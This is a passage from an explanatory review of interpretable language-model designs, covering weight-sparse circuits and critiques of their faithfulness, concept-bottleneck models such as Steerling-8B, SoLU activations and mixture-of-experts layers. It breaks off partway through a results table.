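4. The copied number raises the probability of a closing double mark if it is positive, and of a single mark if it is negative.

An attention head normally compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one. In this circuit the query seemed to be constant, so the key alone would determine which positions the head attends to. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant query preserves most of the query's effect but not quite all of it.

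The two neurons and the attention head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine. The other 32 may matter in other contexts. Over the whole training set, the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. But the team chose this node as a good example and says that other nodes are less clean.

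### Counting brackets by averaging

A harder task is to close a Python list with one square bracket if it is a simple list and with two if it is a list inside another list. A programmer would count the brackets still open. The model gets by with an average:

1. The embedding marks each opening bracket.
2. An attention head in an early layer spreads its attention evenly over all the text so far and averages the marks. The result serves as the model's estimate of how deeply nested the list is.
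3. A later head activates only if the average is high enough, and makes the model close two brackets.

Suppose the mark is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold between 0.125 and 0.25 gives the right answer for both short lists. But the long nested list has a lower average than the short simple one, so the model can be expected to close one bracket too few. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, then found that the full model made it on long lists. They also got the model to close two brackets on a simple list by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list.

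This is better evidence than a high score from the pruned circuit, because the prediction was about how the whole model would behave on a kind of input the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so those models may be averaging too, though other mechanisms could fail in the same way.

The simplest form of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers had to edit the circuit to make it that small. For example, they removed a second layer that boosts the depth signal and scaled up the original signal to compensate. They warn that this kind of editing can hide superposition, and they checked that the second layer mostly repeated the first. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified circuit have another 1,217.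 The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The third circuit tracks whether the variable "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. This account is only partial. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to study, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple. The model behind the bracket and variable circuits can be downloaded as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* and has 0.4 billion parameters, including zeros.

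### Sparser or larger

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. Both models went through the same pruning procedure.

If the total size of the model stays fixed, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more places to put its connections, so it can represent more functions with them, and each neuron ends up with fewer. Readability, in the sense of smaller circuits, can therefore improve along with performance, but the network has to be much larger, with most of its weights set to zero. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

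Circuit size is only an indirect measure of readability. In the more complicated tasks, some concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in a dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful in a network of any width, or that their models were too narrow. Those models had thousands of channels, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

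### The cost of all those zeros

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Most of its weights are zero, so most of the multiplications could in principle be skipped, but the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip the zeros efficiently.

On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply matrices, called Tensor Cores, perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When nonzero weights are scattered at random through a matrix, the Tensor Cores also process nearly all the zeros. The slower units can skip the zeros, but Gao and colleagues found that using them is faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. The chip also has a faster mode for matrices in which every group of four numbers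 contains at least two zeros, which at most doubles the speed.

During training, the algorithm also has to calculate an update for every possible connection, including the missing ones, to decide which to keep. It stores running averages for each of them too, and every model spends part of its training dense because connections are removed gradually. The team expects better software to help with much of this. But it argues that even on a chip designed for them, sparse models couldn't catch up with dense ones, because the chip would need room for wiring that can connect any weight in memory to any arithmetic unit.

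The project note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* justifies this "terrible cost" on the grounds that sparse weights guarantee that the parts interact sparsely. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (2025) thought it unlikely that anyone would ever use the method directly to train a leading model. Gao aims for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which might teach researchers something about how thinking works in general.

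Training a readable model the size of GPT-3 is still far off. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI's sparse models become hard to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but they differ by a factor of thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still describes both the cost and this limit on size as unsolved. In a comment on Gao's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions. Those presumably involve many more parts than closing a string does.

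### Bridges to ordinary models

Even if sparse models take too much compute to use, they might still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a *bridge* between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

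One part of the training makes these translations accurate, and another runs the two models as a hybrid. One model processes the text up to some layer, the bridge translates its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. Either the dense or the sparse model can go first. Training penalises any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. With L places to switch there are 2^L possible mixtures, so training covers only those that switch once.

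In the first test, the researchers used a four-layer dense model and found a channel in its sparse partner that represented the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a double-quoted string, set that channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that represented whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

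So the bridge can find directions that matter in the dense model, but it's less clear that the dense model computes them the same way its partner does. The team calls these results preliminary. It suggests saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusal.

### Circuits the model doesn't use

The strongest criticism came from an attempt to repeat the work. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published by Jacob Drori in February 2026, covers sparse models trained on simple children's stories. Drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

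The main finding held up fairly well. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss, and on the third, only some sparse models did. Drori also compared the circuits with the original models and found that, although the circuits looked readable, they often did something different from the models.

In one task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita went home" and has to continue with "he" or "she". About ten nodes were enough to do this. Drori then changed the task so that the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which is nonsense. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, though there is no reason to expect the original model to contain a mechanism for it. With thousands of nodes to choose from, selecting which ones to keep can create a behaviour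 that the original model didn't have.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names in the pruned circuit. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. In the full model, an attention head attended from the end of the clause back to the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct this head, so in the circuit it attended to every word equally. It still gave the right answer because the information it copied was close to zero everywhere except at the name.

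Drori's most worrying test used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The correct pronoun refers to the first person named. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name's gender to choose the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs got almost every sentence wrong when the genders matched. Studying one of them would have produced a clear, tested explanation that wrongly predicted how the model handles those sentences.

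Part of the cause may be the final rescaling that also contributes to self-repair, since it can turn a pruned model's faint signal for the right answer into a strong one. When Drori held the scale at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The circuits' behaviour on sentences with matching genders improved in a large model but got worse in a smaller one, so rescaling was not the whole explanation.

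Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a promising idea. Drori also set the unused nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages, and this difference may matter. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, though, even choosing between "he" and "she" took around 100 nodes.

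Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The evidence for their bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. The evidence for the 16-fold figure is weaker, because that figure depends on how small a circuit the pruning can find. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a method that doesn't invent circuits before relying on that number.

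### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by studying single weights across ordinary text, without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight and found the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python tests for when the weight matters.

To check a description of a weight, the researchers deleted the weight, then restored it only where the description's test was true. If the description is right, this should undo most of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the test was false should undo very little. Deleting one weight in OpenAI's model raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" removed all of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else removed none. A description passed if restoring the weight where the test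 was true undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it where the test was false undid at most 25%, and the test was true for no more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

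The study's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another version of the work, gives 17 to 35%, which matches the easier test. The sparse models are well ahead on either test. The gap between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training limited their connections.

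Examining individual weights can also reveal more than examining the neuron they feed. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine inputs, and separate inputs matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. For a weight in the string-closing circuit, tests based only on the current token failed badly, and the description passed only when the test could also use earlier tokens.

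The percentages might be too low, since a short Python test can't easily express a condition like "this phrase refers to a person". On the other hand, a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. According to the study, most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if the zeros are included, but in a model that is 99% zeros this would be true even if nobody understood any of the connections. The more important result is that about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable description on the strict test.

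### Adding sparsity afterwards

Several groups have tried to get similar benefits without training a sparse model from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took finished models of up to 7 billion parameters and continued training them with a gate on each attention link between two tokens. The training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the loss below a set limit. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of the links remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges between attention heads and MLP layers. OLMo-7B is much larger than any of OpenAI's sparse models, but its weights stay dense. The method therefore makes it easier to follow how information moves between tokens, but not to understand the computation inside each layer.

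Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated each weight matrix W of a finished model as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. After replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and briefly retraining the remaining numbers, they reached a loss of 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text, not counting GPT-2's original training. On two of four tasks, deleting the circuit they found in the sparse-trained model did little or no harm, so that circuit can't have been necessary. However, only about 68% of the weights were zero, so the experiment is weak evidence about models in which only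 one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Neurons may be readable even without sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model with dense connections on children's stories but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits in ordinary models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. If that holds for large models, it weakens the case for accepting a hundredfold penalty to get readable neurons, though sparse weights would still make it easier to see how the neurons connect.

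OpenAI's longer-term plan depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways, so that circuits found in one kind can guide the search in the other. There is some evidence that they do, since both kinds have trouble predicting the same tokens and make the same mistake on long lists. But Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this similarity is hard to establish. They trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to write steps of simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits the two used. The ten highest-scoring attention heads were largely the same in both. Many heads had tied scores, though, and the overlap dropped sharply when the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, at times close to chance.

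## Can a language model be made to work through named concepts?

Sparse weights make it easier to trace which parts of a model feed into which others, but someone still has to work out what each part means. With a *concept bottleneck*, designers first list concepts that people already understand, then train the network to make its predictions through them.

### Predicting in two steps

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, for networks that classify or grade their inputs. The network works in two steps:

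x → c → y

The first step turns the input x into a list of scores c, one for each concept. The second step computes the prediction y from those scores alone. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer, because the loss has two parts:

L = L_prediction + λ L_concept

The prediction loss measures the error in the final answer, the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and λ sets the balance between them.

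Suppose a network grades arthritis in X-rays of the knee through three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1:

severity = 2.0 × narrowed joint + 1.5 × bone spurs + 0.5 × hardened bone

For one patient, the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, so the severity is 2.3. A doctor notices that the patient tilted the knee, which made the joint look narrower than it is, and changes the first score to 0.1, which lowers the severity to 0.7. The doctor can make this correction without retraining the network or knowing how it processes pixels. But the first step is still an opaque network, so the doctor can't see why it scored the joint as narrow.

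### Side channels and leakage

If two X-rays get the same three scores, the network has to give them the same grade, even if only one shows a fracture. The designers could add "fracture" to the list, but they would have to think of everything that matters and find labels for it. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues say that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. The problem is much worse for language. Knowing that an article is about football and has a formal tone doesn't help a model predict whether the next word is "Tuesday" or "Wednesday".

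Some later designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score, so that it can capture finer distinctions. Others recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel of unlabelled numbers z, so that y = f(c, z). The side channel can carry information missing from the concept list, but it can also duplicate information about the listed concepts. In the knee example, z might contain a second estimate of how narrow the joint is, and the doctor's correction would then have little effect.

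This is *leakage*, where information reaches the output by a route that the readable labels do not describe. Leakage can also happen without a side channel. Suppose the network scores a narrowed joint 0.99 if the X-ray comes from one hospital and 0.90 if it comes from another. A doctor would read both scores as "narrowed", and the concept loss, −ln c, is only 0.01 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. But a flexible second step can use the gap to tell the hospitals apart, which lowers the prediction loss if one hospital's patients are usually sicker. A doctor who changes 0.90 to 1 would then also make the second step treat the patient as coming from the other hospital.

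One remedy is to train the second step on the true concept labels, which are exactly 0 or 1, so it can't learn to use small differences between scores. The drawback is that it is never trained on the uncertain scores it will get in real use.

Chung-En Sun and colleagues brought the side-channel design to language models in 2025 with a system called CB-LLM. They used ChatGPT to define small sets of concepts for particular tasks, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. An unlabelled channel carries everything else. To keep the concepts out of that channel, they used adversarial training: they trained one part of the system to recover the concept from the channel, and trained the channel to prevent this. If this works, turning down "sport" should reduce talk of sport, because the unlabelled channel doesn't carry the same information. With so few concepts, though, nearly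 every word choice still has to depend on the unlabelled channel.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Most of the results come from Guide Labs' own staff, and the company has a commercial interest in them because it sells the technology. It has released the model's weights, so other researchers can test the model.

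Steerling needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of training text. Guide Labs (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how a pipeline called Atlas produced them:

1. Mistral-Small-3.1, an existing language model, read 44 million short passages and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each, covering things like subject, purpose and tone. This gave 14 million different tags.
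2. Software grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral named the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.
3. Guide Labs added 126 labels from fixed lists, mainly tones and references to demographic groups, for a total of 33,732.
4. A smaller network learned to predict the labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages.

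The concepts include "Infant feeding nutrition", "Fire behavior and resistance" and "Careers in sales and support". About 38% of them are science concepts, which reflects the mix of training text.

The labels are noisy. A judge model rated how strongly each label was present in its passage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The original tags averaged 3.62, while the labels from the final network averaged 2.94. The judge was the same Mistral model that had written the tags and named the concepts. People who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave slightly higher ratings than the judge did, which is somewhat reassuring.

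A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also tested the names on people. For each concept, it listed the words with the highest *lift*:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

The lift of a word w for a concept c is how many times more common w is in passages labelled with c than in the text as a whole. If "goalkeeper" makes up one word in 500 in passages about football and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 200. Nine people saw word lists based on lift for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names, and tried to name each one. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% incoherent.

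Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them. So the Atlas names seem to describe the passages well, at least for this small sample. But the study compared names with words in the training text, and its results would have been the same if Guide Labs had never trained Steerling, so they are not evidence about what the model does with the concepts.

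### Splitting a representation into three parts

Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. In most other ways it is a transformer, whose 32 layers produce a vector h of 4,096 numbers at each position. An ordinary transformer would send h straight to the unembedding. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

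h = k̂ + û + ε

The named part is k̂ = Σ k_i K_i, where k_i is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how active concept i is, and K_i is a direction the model has learned for that concept. The discovered part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model develops without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting the other two parts. At each position, the finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 discovered ones.

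The step from h to the scores is linear, so every score splits in the same way. If W_y is the vector the model uses to score token y, concept i adds k_i (K_i · W_y) to the score. Here is an example with invented numbers, for the text "She put her savings into":

| Part | Activation | Added to "shares" | Added to "flour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing (named) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 |
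| Cooking (named) | 0.1 | 0.1 × −1.0 = −0.1 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 |
| One discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Residual | | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total score | | 2.9 | 1.0 |

If these were the only two options, the model would output "shares" with probability 87%. Setting only "investing" to zero changes the totals to 0.9 and 1.4, and the probability falls to 38%. A user can calculate this effect before making the change.

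The decomposition is exact because the residual is whatever is left over, so the three parts would add up to h however badly the concepts described it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside account of the architecture, includes the same two steps, in which the model removes the concept information to get the residual and then adds it back. Unless someone edits a concept, skipping the concept layer and sending h straight to the final step would give the same scores. The split also isn't unique. With about 135,000 concept directions in 4,096 dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum of them.

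Whether the split means anything therefore depends on training. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, Guide Labs uses three others:

- The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a passage and doesn't specify which token expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept is active at one token or more, 1 − Π(1 − k_t). If a concept has an activation of 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, this is 0.75.
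- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to match whatever the correct named concepts leave unexplained, which shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, to stop them from carrying the same information. It measures only linear correlation, so the parts could still share information in more complicated ways.

Training also randomly drops some of the residual, so that the model can't rely on it too much.

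For most of training, Steerling sometimes uses the true labels in place of its own concept scores, to guard against leakage. In a trial with smaller models, the judge model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept favoured. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when the models used true labels at least half the time, but only about 2.6 when the labels' share fell to zero. Scores on ordinary benchmarks were about the same in both cases, so they would not have revealed that the names fitted the concepts less well. Guide Labs phased out the true labels late in Steerling's training, but the match seems to have been stable by then, and the final model's rating was 3.77.

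### How much of a prediction has a name?

According to Guide Labs, 87.6% of Steerling's prediction comes from concepts and the rest from the residual. For each token, the company calculates

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

and averages the results. In the example, the named concepts together add 1.9 to the score for "shares", the discovered concept adds 0.6 and the residual 0.4. Concepts therefore account for 86% of the score, but named concepts account for only 66%. The 87.6% figure also counts both kinds, and Steerling has three discovered concepts for every named one, so the named share could be much lower.

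Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples of discovered concepts, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. These are readable enough, but Steerling still depends on post-hoc interpretability for them, because people had to work out what they meant after training, much as they do for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

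The measure also counts the size of a contribution, whether or not it affects which token the model favors. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the scores of two tokens, while the residual adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The concepts get 91% of the credit for each score, but the first token is more likely, with a probability of 88%, entirely because of the residual.

Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the finished model can do those tasks without the residual. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how much the model can do with named concepts alone.

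A model trained without a residual from the start performs worse. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that used only named and discovered concepts. When Guide Labs later compared small models with and without a residual, the one without it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and the other about 36%. Guessing would give 25%. The company kept the residual, so even a list of 135,000 concepts left out something useful.

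### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Steerling generated advice to spread the risk when asked whether to put all one's savings into a single stock. The concepts that contributed most to one part of its answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address".

A method called *integrated gradients* can also show which words in the prompt affected Steerling's output. For each prompt token, the method moves in small steps from the embedding of the mask symbol to the embedding of the real token. At each step it measures how quickly the output's score is changing, and it adds up the results. The mask symbol is a useful starting point because it appeared constantly in Steerling's training, so the model learned to treat it as missing information. Language models that only predict the next token usually have no such symbol, so researchers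 have to use a substitute that the model wasn't trained to treat this way. Steerling's advantage is only partial, because the steps in between are blends of the mask and word embeddings, which never appeared in its training.

A third tool finds the training passages most similar to an output. A separate, smaller model produced the index of 11 billion passages, so another small network converts Steerling's internal vector into a form that the index can use. Guide Labs says in its technical paper that the tool measures similarity and doesn't estimate what the model would have written without a given passage. The company's *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) is less careful and refers to documents that "shaped" an output. But thousands of passages presumably recommend spreading investment risk, so deleting the closest match might not have changed Steerling's answer.

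### Steering with concepts

To make Steerling write about a concept, a user adds the concept's direction to the model's internal vectors, from a chosen layer onwards. Most steering methods have to estimate a direction from a finished model's activations, but Steerling's is one of the model's parameters. Even so, the exact formula for the last step can't predict the effect of steering, because the added vector goes through several non-linear layers before it reaches the concept layer.

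At first, steering worked poorly. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions, because Steerling had never encountered such changes in training. Guide Labs then included four short phases of steering practice in the last stage of training. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 2 on how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read:

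| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before the last stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the last stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the last stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering gets more of the concept into the text, but the text reads less well. Overall, steering works about as well as putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. It could still be useful when a developer wants control that doesn't depend on the prompt.

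Guide Labs' final method for suppressing a concept subtracts the concept's contribution to a token's score only where that contribution is positive. Subtracting it from every token's score raises the scores of tokens that the concept had been lowering. When Guide Labs did this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

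*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports an outside comparison that supports the claim that the concepts control related words. The comparison involved suppressing or adding groups of related concepts in several concept-based models. In Steerling, suppressing a group reduced the probability of its associated tokens to almost zero, and adding the group raised it again. Steerling showed the sharpest contrast of the models compared, though the test used only 64 samples.

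Controlling which words a model produces is easier than correcting its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling-8B to study medical questions and concluded that mechanistic methods couldn't correct language models' errors, even when the models' internal representations were nearly perfect. The study describes Steerling's concepts as coming from a curated medical library, but only about 8% of them concern medicine. Correction might work better with a library that covers medicine in more detail.

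Combining concepts could also have unexpected effects. Steerling steers towards several concepts at once by adding their directions. Hewitt found pairs of vectors that each steered an ordinary language model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated task. Hewitt didn't test Steerling, so the result is mainly a reason to test combinations before relying on them.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

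The most basic objection to Steerling's explanations is that they cover only the last step. By the time h reaches the concept layer, 32 layers have done most of the computation. If Steerling added 36 and 59, the concept layer might attribute the answer to a concept for arithmetic, but that wouldn't show whether the model had carried a one or used a memorised table.

The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects to using labels in training because this could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. It compares the practice to the "most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Taken literally, the objection is wrong about the model's last step, where changing a concept's activation changes the scores by a known amount. But a concept could also become active because of a decision the model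 has already made. For example, "Risk and Danger" might be active because earlier layers had already determined that the model would give a warning, for reasons that have no label.

Guide Labs' reply is a set of five conditions that a faithful explanation should meet:

| Condition | What it requires | Steerling's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explanation uses variables that are part of the computation | Met for the last step |
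| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes a variable | Exact in the concept layer, but not when steering earlier layers |
| Validity | Training covered changes of that kind | Steering met this only after the extra practice |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes | Partly tested |
| Coverage | The variables account for enough of the prediction | 87.6%, including discovered concepts |

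The first three conditions are a good answer to the charge that the concepts have no causal effect. They answer the objection about the earlier layers less well, because they concern only the variables an explanation mentions. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model, but its term "inherently interpretable" could easily give users that impression.

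Interpretation is the hardest condition to check. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The formula would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but the label would describe only part of what the concept encodes. The release announcement reports that Steerling detects its named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, where 50% is chance. This shows that the activations rise when the concept is present, but they could also carry other information. Researchers could test for this by comparing passages that express the same concepts but differ in something the labels don't mention, such as the writer's gender, and checking whether the activations differ too.

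So the reply succeeds for a fairly narrow claim. Users can see named quantities in the last step and calculate how changing them there would affect the scores. They can't learn from those quantities how the model reached its decision, which is what people usually want to know when they ask why a model said something. That would require readable parts in the earlier layers as well. One attempt at this, Codebook Features, restricts the vectors inside a network to combinations of a few entries from a learned list. The entries have no labels in advance, and researchers have tried the method only on fairly small models.

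## Can the parts of a network be designed to do one job each?

In Steerling, the named concepts come after 32 layers that work much like those of any other transformer. Other researchers have redesigned the layers themselves, hoping that training would give each part a single job without anyone labeling concepts in advance.

### Making neurons compete

In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's non-linear function acts on that neuron alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

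SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums the neurons computed. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. Each neuron's output is its weighted sum times its share.

Suppose a feature produces a vector of length 4 in a layer of four neurons. If the feature is all in one neuron, SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so the layer passes on nearly all of it. If it is spread evenly, SoLU(2, 2, 2, 2) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 1. Training should therefore favour giving each important feature its own neuron.

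The team trained models of five sizes with and without SoLU, then examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing whether it used SoLU. They spent a minute or two reading the passages that most strongly activated each neuron, and counted the neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of those activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. One neuron was active only for numbers used to count people. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance. Larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

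On its own, SoLU also made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step called layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, brought the models to within about 5% of ordinary ones in effective size. But when no neuron is strongly active, the rescaling enlarges whatever output there is, including features spread over many neurons, which can undo SoLU's effect.

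One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably makes some features clearer while hiding others in weak activations. Their test of interpretability couldn't detect this because it used only the strongest activations, and they later became more pessimistic about it. The recovery in performance is some evidence that networks benefit from superposition, though the rescaling may also have helped by making training easier, the original reason for adding it.

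### Many small experts

Instead of making features compete for neurons, a designer can provide more neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate MLPs, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token:

y = Σ ω_j f_j(x)

The router gives each expert j a weight ω_j, which is zero if the router doesn't choose that expert. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that this makes the layer mathematically the same as one very wide MLP with most of its neurons switched off. The network gets the extra width without computing most of it.

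Having more experts seems to make each one more specialised. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that one expert in a 32-expert image classifier handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, each increasingly handled a single class of image.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds each one by combining one of 512 first parts with one of 512 second parts. Park and colleagues report that they could remove knowledge of a subject or a language, or reduce toxic output, without harming general performance. Steering the model towards a topic is harder. A forum explainer, also titled *Monet*, suggests that this would be easy if the router chose one expert at a time, because a user could swap that expert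 for another.

Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, has only eight experts per layer but makes their activations sparse. Its neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons, estimating this from the experts' weights without running them. To test the design, the team trained small models on written records of chess games. The position of the pieces is known at every move, so the team could check how well neurons identify facts about the board (coverage) and how much of the board someone could reconstruct from them.

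| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, like GPT-2 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
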